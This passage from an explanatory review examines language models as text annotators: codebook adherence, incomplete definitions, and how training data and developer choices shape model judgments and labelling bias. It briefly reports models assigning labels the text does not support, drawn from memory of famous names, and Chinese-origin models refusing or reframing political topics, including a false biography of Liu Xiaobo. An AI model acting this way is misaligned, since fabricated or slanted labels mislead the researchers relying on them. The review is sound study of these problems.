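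The gain was much smaller when the researchers scored only whether an event was cooperation or conflict. The names alone reached 0.893 and the full codebook 0.914, presumably because the everyday meanings are usually enough. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, similarly found that models often relied on their own understanding of the labels in general tasks and benefited more from definitions in specialised ones. "Hateful" and "toxic" are familiar words, so a model may score well on them but depart from the codebook in the cases where the researcher's definition is unusual.

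The order of the codebook's entries also affected the labels. When He and colleagues reversed the order, 21.2% of the labels on a set of 312 texts changed. An annotator that applied the rules consistently would have given the same labels both times.

### Labelling from memory

The tests described so far used mostly small or old models. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three current commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) to see whether they would label people based on the text or on information learned in training.

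The researchers chose 995 public figures with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and wrote short texts about ordinary people who happened to share their names. They then made a copy of each text with an invented name in place of the famous one, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name. The models had to label each person's occupation, age group, country and gender using only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text didn't say.

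All three models recognised more than 90% of the famous names. But when a text contradicted their prior knowledge of a person, for instance by describing the person as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of them ever chose the answer based on that knowledge. Current models can evidently set prior knowledge aside when the text supplies different information.

When the text gave no answer, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes labelled people based on a famous name. One text said only that someone called Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables, and Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. Across such texts, Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used their name than when it used an invented one. The difference was 14.9 points for age group and 6.8 points for country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" for all three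 attributes on these texts.

Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to people with famous names, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would reveal almost no errors. Human coders who recognised the name might make the same mistake, so even a comparison with human reference labels could miss it. The errors would also affect some people more than others, since the model filled in occupations more often for figures with steady public attention than for those briefly in the news.

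Instructions meant to encourage careful work made the problem worse. When Wang and Song warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, the effect on occupation labels grew by 8.7 points. When they promised a bonus for every specific answer, it grew by 12.4 points.

The effect also appeared in judgments less factual than occupation. When the models rated job applicants from text with almost no relevant information about them, a famous name raised the leadership score by 0.22 points out of ten with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The GPT-5.6 Luna result was less certain because it was not statistically reliable in the data the researchers held back for confirmation. Wang and Song did not test political labels such as partisanship, but a model could plausibly label a vague speech using what it learned about the speaker in training.

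A reminder that the person in the text was not the celebrity of the same name removed the effect on occupation, age and country, as did replacing names with a placeholder. However, the reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna less accurate at labelling gender, even when the text made the gender clear. Replacing names avoided this problem, but it would not suit a study in which applying the codebook depends on knowing who is speaking.

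### When the definition itself is incomplete

A model can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce the wrong data if the instructions omit something important. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete definition. It also compares how four existing codebooks define a protest.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
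|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | One person, by implication | None |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Separate subtype for riots | Included |
| Online protests | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | Separate subtype | Not coded |

These definitions serve different purposes, so none is the correct one. But a report of angry young people smashing shop windows would count as a protest under some of them and not under others. A researcher who asks a model only whether a text describes a protest leaves the choice of definition to the model.

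In older projects, human annotators often exposed gaps in the researcher's definition. During pilot rounds they asked whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, and the researcher had to decide. Halterman and Keith argue that language models remove this pressure because they return plausible labels rather than questions. They call this "silent failure". The risk is practical because most of the prompts that Desai and colleagues examined gave the concept only as a word or short phrase.

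An invented example shows how this can reverse a finding. Suppose a researcher believes that peaceful protests win votes for the opposition, and each one does raise the opposition's share of the local vote by 2 points, while each violent protest lowers it by 8. The codebook doesn't mention violence, so the annotators include both kinds, and 30% of the events they mark are violent. The average effect is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8, or −1 point. The researcher would conclude that protests hurt the opposition, even though peaceful ones help it.

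A more accurate model wouldn't fix this, because it would reproduce the same mixture of events more faithfully. Statistical correction wouldn't fix it either. The usual methods use a sample of human labels to estimate and remove the model's errors, but people using the same incomplete codebook would also include the violent events. Correction would therefore move the estimate closer to the wrong answer of −1.

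Halterman and Keith confirmed this reasoning with a simulation. They generated data in which peaceful protests had a small positive effect on an outcome and violent protests had a strong negative effect. Each of the 250 runs used 10,000 machine labels and 1,000 human labels. With a codebook that excluded violence, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect, and more accurate machine labels made them more precise. With a codebook that didn't address violence, the estimates were biased no matter how accurate the machine labels were.

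The simulation shows what happens if a codebook omits something that affects the outcome, but not how often such omissions occur. If violent and peaceful protests had the same effect, the omission would not harm this estimate. Human annotators with a vague codebook can produce biased data too, but a researcher using a model can now label a whole collection without ever having to answer an annotator's question.

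Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. First, it should settle every point that experts consider relevant to whether a text belongs in the category and that might affect the result. Second, two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Both tests assume that each text has one correct label once the definition is complete. Nakamura and colleagues disagree, because they think some texts will have more than one reasonable reading under any usable codebook.

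### What clearer codebooks can fix

Rewriting a codebook can help both people and models. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one category, agreement among their three human coders more than doubled. Several recent models then agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, with alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. The texts stayed the same, so the new wording must have caused the improvement, and models that did not use it would not have improved. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the older and smaller models, did worse with the longer instructions.

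Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a way to decide when to rewrite a codebook. A team first finds the categories the model labels worst and the ones it confuses them with. Someone then reads five to ten of the disputed texts alongside the codebook. If the rule is clear and the model's label violates it, the error is in the model's labeling. If the human label contradicts the rule, or similar texts have different human labels, the problem is in the reference labels. If the rule is vague or contradictory, the team rewrites it and tests the new version on fresh texts. If settling the dispute would require a new decision about the concept, the team records the issue and leaves the wording unchanged, because rewording wouldn't resolve it.

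They applied this to reports of political violence in Pakistan. Under the codebook, the assassination label applied when someone found a body with bullet wounds, so Llama 3.3 70B used it for unexplained killings. The revised entry required some sign that the killer had singled out the victim and assigned unexplained deaths to the category "other", which also received a clearer definition. On fresh reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, but the average across all 12 categories barely changed. The same revisions improved the "other" labels of a second model, Gemma 4 31B.

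The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, but this was because the human labels were inconsistent. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on militants. Tai and Li left that entry unchanged, since no rewording could have matched both sets of labels.

In their other case, on how national leaders claim credit after European Union summits, revising the codebook based on Gemma's errors improved Gemma's labels but made Llama's worse. A team that changes models may therefore have to test its codebook again. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also found that the best codebook for a model may not be the one that experts would write for people. A codebook that models revised with expert advice on selected points produced better machine labels than one that experts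 had spent months revising.

The credit-claiming codebook also shows how much a written document can leave out. The original coders, who had trained together over several rounds, reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who used only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the rules probably existed only in the first team's discussions, so later coders and models had no access to them.

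Higher agreement does not fully resolve Halterman and Keith's concern. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and reviewing the texts on which they disagree, which should reveal many vague rules. But if every model and every coder takes "protest" to include riots, they won't disagree, and the estimate in the example above is still −1. To find the mismatch, someone has to compare the codebook with the theory, which is only about peaceful protests.

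## How a developer's values get into a model's judgments

When a codebook leaves a question open, an annotator model still returns a label, and its training determines which one it chooses. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and company policy. Values can enter at either stage, and the language of the prompt can affect which ones appear in an answer.

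Developers choose some of a model's values, for example when they write a rule about hateful content, and governments impose others by law. The model also learns values from its training text that its developers didn't choose and may not know about, so a company's stated policy is an incomplete guide to how its model will judge a text.

### Values in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an inherited value from its source to a model's answers in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or an official app had distributed. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched. This was 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language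 Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in place.

To test the effect of such text, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

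The experiment shows that state media text can make a model lean towards the Chinese government, though Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before, and commercial models may react differently. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from the state articles, so the articles were probably in their training data. A model could pick up this lean without either company favouring the Chinese government. The effect may be larger in languages with little text online. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

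### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

Many developers use a reward model in post-training to score answers, and these scores guide the training of another model. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on preference labels, which are judgments that one of two answers is better. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models keep the values of the models they started from.

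The researchers took ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. Each reward model scored every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then compared the ranks of two groups of words from a list that psychologists had validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

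When asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effects were medium, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

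The preference labels cannot explain all of this. One developer trained two reward models on the same labels, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama-based model still gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom", while the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love".

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the models from which the reward models start, both after post-training and in the base versions. To find the words that most separate Llama from Gemma, they gave each word a score:

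score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma answers with the word, and q is the probability that Llama does. The second factor is large when the models differ, and the first shrinks the score of words that neither would use. If Llama answered "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 5%, the score would be 0.225 × 2.08, or 0.47. Among the roughly 85,500 items in the actual comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

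More preference labels reduced the difference but did not always remove it. The researchers trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 labels, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers needed around 100,000 labels or more to largely close it. Even that many did not close the gap between either of these models and one that started from Alibaba's Qwen. Another Llama and Gemma pair, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 labels, still differed strikingly, perhaps because the method used to train that pair preserves more of the original model.

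These are mostly one-word answers to unusual questions, and they show how two model families differ, not how far either is from neutral. There is also no sign that Meta set out to favour freedom or Google to favour love. But a company that builds on either model can start with a preference it did not choose, and the company's own training may not remove that preference.

### What post-training adds

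Post-training brings in more people. Some write example answers, some judge which answers are better, and others write the rules that both groups follow. Sometimes another model judges the answers instead.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese companies. They described disputes between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Each country appeared in both roles, so a model that always sided with the defender would not seem to favour either country.

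On a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour China, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which chance could explain. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. An instruction to be as neutral as possible reduced the preference by about half. The model even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland.

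The other models shifted less consistently. All three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, but only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The fourth Chinese model, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly against China. With seven models, chance could produce a six-to-one split in the expected direction (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

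The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a lean that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Training a model to be helpful or cautious could also change how it judges countries as a side effect, and companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell which step was responsible. A lean that first appears in post-training is therefore not necessarily one the developer wanted.

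Other work suggests that pretraining and post-training both contribute. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) attributes much of the bias it measured to pretraining, but found that each later stage added more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped post-training data between models and found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. That study concerned errors of reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about values.

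### Stated aims and descriptions of politicians

A developer's public statements are the most direct evidence of the values it chose. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) quotes Meta's announcement that leading models had historically leaned left and that its goal was "to remove bias from our AI models". The paper also notes that xAI aimed to position its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. The developers of Teuken, a German model, set out to make it reflect European values better than English-centred models do.

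Such aims do not always explain how a model behaves. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. The prompt asked only for a description. In a new conversation, the same model then rated on a five-point scale how positively the description portrayed the person. The researchers tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and compared the average ratings for each tag.

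Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and multiculturalism. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was the most favourable of the American models to people with progressive views, while Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Grok's position fits xAI's stated "anti-woke" aim, but that aim isn't needed to explain it, because the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and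 disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's to those associated with central planning.

Buyl and colleagues collected these answers in late 2024, so the answers reflect older models. The researchers did not try to identify what caused the differences, and they reject the idea of a neutral position from which to measure bias. Because each model rated its own descriptions, a high score could mean that it wrote a flattering description, rated generously, or both.

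### Refusals and national law

Safety policies determine which requests a model refuses, and each refusal leaves an item unlabelled. Chinese law also affects these policies. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

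In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Refusal rates differed less between Chinese and English questions than between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or a general tendency to refuse cannot fully explain it.

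ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less. They compared existing models at two points in time and do not claim to have proved that the rules were the cause.

Counting refusals would miss much of the effect. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that 10.9% of answers framed a topic as the Chinese state does, while 4.1% were explicit refusals. An annotator model that reframed topics this way would still return a valid label, leaving no gap in the data.

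Some apparent refusals come from formatting, not policy. In Bladon and Bent's test, the Chinese model GLM 4 seemed never to choose a country because it started a new line before each answer. Once the researchers allowed for this, the model answered almost every question.

### The language of the prompt

The same model can lean differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and English about Chinese leaders and institutions. They translated the answers into the same language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing which language each question had been asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

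The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable to its government answers in its language tended to be, compared with answers in English. This correlation could have several causes, but one would expect it if state media had shaped the training text. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5, a newer model.

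Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of language and country of origin together in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. They tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one French one on seven topics in US–China relations, and collected 19,712 answers. They put each question in two opposite forms, because some models tend to agree with any statement. For example, they asked whether a model agreed that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and also whether it agreed with the reverse. A model that agreed with both statements would score +1 and −1, which average to zero, while one that agreed with the first and disagreed with the second would score +1 both times.

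On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. All five Chinese models were on the pro-China side, while the American ones fell on both sides of zero. The gap between the two groups was smallest on the role of the dollar (0.14) and largest on Taiwan (1.50).

| Factor | Share of the variance in answers |
|---|---|
| Topic | 9.2% |
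| Country of origin | 9.1% |
| Language of the question | 8.8% |
| Which of the two opposite forms | 0.1% |

Averaging repeated answers to remove random noise raised the share of variation explained by a model's country of origin to 12.0%. Origin therefore matters, but it doesn't explain most of the variation, including large differences between models from the same country. Language mattered almost as much as origin. All 11 models became more pro-China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points, while the effect of Portuguese was about a seventh as large.

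Bladon and Bent's results were less uniform. Five of their seven post-trained models became more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, which could easily be chance. On average, the post-trained models shifted slightly more than their base versions, but that difference could also be chance. Bladon and Bent also varied the language of the scenario and the question separately. For the French model Mistral, the scenario's language mattered more. Mistral scored −3.02 with both in English, −1.09 with only the question in Chinese, and −0.03 with only the scenario in Chinese. These scores are uncertain because Mistral often gave no usable answer in English. But if labelling works the same way, writing the codebook in English would not prevent a shift when the posts are in Chinese.

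### Whether harmlessness and honesty lead to the left

Hagendorff argues that any model successfully trained to be harmless and honest will inevitably lean left. In practice, he says, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. These rules reflect care and fairness, which liberals emphasise. The main developers' published rules do not require models to honour authority or tradition, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty means following the best evidence, including on climate science and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. He also cites research in which training models to be more truthful increased their left lean. He concludes that researchers who call the lean a bias are in effect arguing against alignment, the effort to make models behave according to human values.

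Part of his case is that the lean comes from post-training rather than from the pre-training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check this. The researchers sampled the training data of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes the data from each stage, and used two language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

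| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers in post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data in post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The pretraining data for two other models had ratios of 2.27 and 2.55. OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way as its post-trained versions on eight policy issues, though the lean was not statistically reliable on two of them. So the lean starts before harmlessness training. But the post-training data is more one-sided than the pretraining data, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that base models are often fairly neutral and move left after post-training. Hagendorff is probably right that post-training strengthens the lean, but wrong to suggest that pretraining contributes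 little.

The ratios themselves come from machine labels. In a test on news articles, the two models identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the ratios may understate the skew to the left. The models also labeled only 2% to 6% of the training documents as political, so mislabeling even a small share of the neutral documents could distort the ratios in either direction. However, a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning material in the pretraining data.

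Hagendorff's stronger claim, that the lean is inevitable, depends on what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion believe it harms a child, and opponents of a higher minimum wage often say it harms low-paid workers. A rule against harm does not settle such disputes until someone decides whose account of harm to use. Honesty doesn't favour only one side either. An honest model would have to report that nuclear power causes few deaths for the energy it produces, which many environmentalists find unwelcome. The differences among American models also suggest that developers have some control over the size of the lean, although Buyl and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether any model is right of centre.

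Even if Hagendorff were right about opinions, the standard for a labelling task is the codebook. If the codebook exempts arguments for stricter immigration rules, a model that marks them as hateful has made an error, and an honest model would follow the definition it was given.

### From a developer's origin to a lean in labels

A given lean is hard to trace to a particular developer decision because models from two companies differ in training text, size, languages and post-training all at once. Guey and colleagues tested one model per developer for most of their sample, so they treat the effect of origin as an association, not a cause. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model, as Bladon and Bent did, removes many of these differences but cannot show what the company intended. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time, such as Waight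 and colleagues' extra pretraining and Christian and colleagues' matched reward models. Both show that a developer could inherit values without choosing them.

A model's opinions may also lean one way without its labels doing so. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label the stance of 1,505 answers that a simple program could not score. Its own answers to the questions were the most pro-US of the 11 models, but its labels matched a Chinese model's 97.9% of the time, with almost no consistent difference in either direction. On 150 answers chosen to be difficult, it gave the same label as a person 82.7% of the time and the opposite stance only 4.7% of the time. However, recognising which side an answer takes is fairly easy, and a lean might affect labels more on a vaguer question, such as whether a post is hateful.

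*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes research on models that showed little racial prejudice when a text stated a person's race, but substantial bias when the text signalled it through African American English. A team that only asked such a model for its views on race would not learn how it might label posts written in that dialect.

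## Value differences found in labelling tasks

A model's stated opinions don't show how it will label texts, so researchers have to look for value bias in the labels themselves. They check whether labels change when only the name of a group or party changes, and whether errors run mostly in one direction. Either pattern could come from a value bias, a vague label definition or a weak model. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of models available in late 2026.

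### Hate speech about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates and scored them with seven systems. Most of the sentences were hostile, and each hostile sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a phrase such as "are ruining our country" or "are too sensitive", usually followed by a call to act. The groups included Catholics, refugees, veterans, "woke people" and members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of the names were slurs. Every group appeared in the same hostile sentences, so any gap between a system's average scores for two groups must come from their names.

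Four of the systems were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Two were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the last was Google's Perspective, which scores toxicity. The prompt for the language models asked for a verdict and a rating from 1 to 10 but didn't define hate speech. The other three systems used their developers' built-in categories. The test therefore shows what each system labels as hate speech by default, not how well it follows a codebook.

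On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences was 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service, 0.797 with Mistral Large, 0.569 with GPT-4o and 0.514 with Perspective. The averages for the other three lay between 0.583 and 0.714. The systems also differed on particular groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
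| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

The scores for "woke people" span 0.526 points and those for Christians 0.382, but part of this spread arises because the systems' scores measured different things. The language models rated how hateful a sentence was, while the moderation services reported their confidence that it was hateful. A service could report 95% confidence that a mild insult is hate speech, while a language model could also flag it but rate it only 5 out of 10. The services also used different cut-offs, with Mistral's flagging anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. The average scores therefore don't show how many labels would change if a team switched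 systems.

Comparing two groups within one system avoids this problem. OpenAI's service gave much higher scores to hostile sentences about Christians than to the same sentences about "woke people", as if it treated religion, but not being "woke", as a protected category. That matches the definition Fasching and Lelkes use, which covers hostility based on characteristics that the law or platform rules protect, such as race, gender and sexual orientation. It also matches the definition used by the team studying hateful speech on a platform, which includes religion but not political views. Under either definition, the high score that Mistral's service gave to sentences about "woke people" would be a mistake, but if the definition covered political groups, OpenAI's low score would be the mistake instead.

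Averaged across all seven systems, scores were highest for hostility based on sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lower for ideology and education (both 0.557) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500). Scores for sexual orientation, gender and race also varied least. The systems seem to roughly agree on which groups hate speech rules protect and to disagree more about other groups. However, the race and sexual orientation categories contained many slurs, which would raise their averages and make the systems' scores more similar.

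Fasching and Lelkes also tested sentences that praised groups, such as by saying their members were great people. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists and Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Such praise doesn't attack anyone, so it wouldn't count as hate speech under a codebook that defines hate speech as an attack, though some people would want a filter to catch it. Mistral's service also averaged more than 0.1 on praise for Republicans, blind people and white-collar workers. Those scores are hard to defend under any definition, but such a mixed list of groups doesn't suggest a political motive.

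For sentences that praised a group but referred to it with an anti-Black slur, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. The two systems apparently differed on whether a slur is hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, a question that researchers can settle with one line in the codebook.

Including a definition in the prompt would help only if the model followed it. Before the main test, the researchers tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and some of the prompts contained definitions of hate speech. Each language model's labels barely changed across prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. This fits Casanova and colleagues' finding that supplying the right definition changed only about one label in nine. But alpha could be that high even if labels changed for a few disputed groups, since most of the sentences may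 have been clear cases.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which system was right or whether the systems disagreed more than people would. The template sentences also lack the context and coded language of real posts.

### Offensive posts and views on abortion

Comparing a model's labels with human labels on real posts shows which way the model errs. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the source of the Zephyr table, tested three small open models on six tweet-labelling tasks: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The prompts named the labels but did not define them. When given a plain instruction to label the tweet, the models made the following errors on the first two tasks.

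| Model | Offensive: miss rate | Offensive: false alarm rate | Hate speech: miss rate | Hate speech: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr missed almost three quarters of the offensive tweets and rarely marked a harmless one as offensive. Mistral and Qwen found nearly all the hateful tweets but also marked more than half of the harmless ones as hateful. They put the prevalence of hate speech at 75.2% and 70.6%, while people had marked 43% of the tweets as hateful. Some of the false alarms may reflect a broader idea of hate speech than the dataset's, since the prompts gave no definition.

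Mistral and Qwen both missed more than a quarter of the offensive tweets, even though "offensive" sounds like a milder label than "hate speech", so neither model was strict in general. A team that had checked Mistral only on hate speech would have expected it to label too many tweets as offensive, and might not have looked for the offensive tweets it missed.

On abortion, all three models erred in the same direction. The human labels counted 67.5% of 280 tweets as against abortion, 16.4% as in favour and 16.1% as neither. The models found far less opposition under every prompt:

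| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Stress on safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Model described as a classification function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Brief reasoning before the label | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

With the plain instruction, the shortfall in "against" labels was about 40 percentage points for Zephyr and 24 for Mistral and Qwen. Even if every "against" label was correct, Zephyr must have missed at least 59% of the tweets that opposed abortion, and Mistral and Qwen at least 35% each. Chance in a sample of 280 tweets can't explain gaps that large, though it could explain many of the smaller differences between prompts. Asking for reasoning helped Mistral but slightly hurt Qwen, so no prompt fixed the problem for all three models.

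The paper calls this neutrality bias because the models used "none" too often. It attributes the errors on all three tasks to social desirability, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable. On this account, one model avoids a harsh label like "offensive", another overuses "hate speech" so as not to seem permissive, and all of them soften strong political views. This explanation is very hard to refute because it predicts both too few and too many hateful labels.

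Limited ability could also explain much of the pattern. Mistral's average F1 across the labels was 0.622 on hate speech and 0.624 on irony, where neither label is more respectable than the other. A weak model might also label an anti-abortion tweet "none" because its argument is indirect, such as a line about heartbeats that never mentions abortion.

The abortion results could instead come from a liberal lean. Most of the tweets opposed abortion, so a reluctance to take sides would also remove mostly conservative labels. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could test whether the models miss tweets in favour of abortion at a similar rate, or use a topic on which most tweets take the liberal side. The same collection has sets of tweets on feminism and atheism that might be suitable.

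The study shows that three models given the same prompt can distort a category by very different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. It can't show that post-training produced the errors, because the models also differ in their base model and training data.

### Party names in statements about immigration

An experiment can better isolate a political influence by changing one word in a text. In 2018 the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, and then added a party name at random, or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for...". Ten people labelled the statements as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration and multiculturalism. These labellers rated statements more positively when the name was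 that of the left-wing Greens and more negatively when it was that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of two centrist parties made no clear difference.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The instructions explained what counted as positive and negative, so the models had more guidance than in either of the studies above. Each model labelled every statement five times, once with each of the four party names and once with no party name.

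Adding the Greens' name to statements raised GPT-4o's share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the centre-left Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7 points. The Freedom Party's name raised the share of negative labels by 17.2 points, and the centre-right People's Party's name had a small negative effect. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, measured by alpha, was 0.68 on statements carrying the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on those carrying the Freedom Party's, a difference that an overall alpha would not show.

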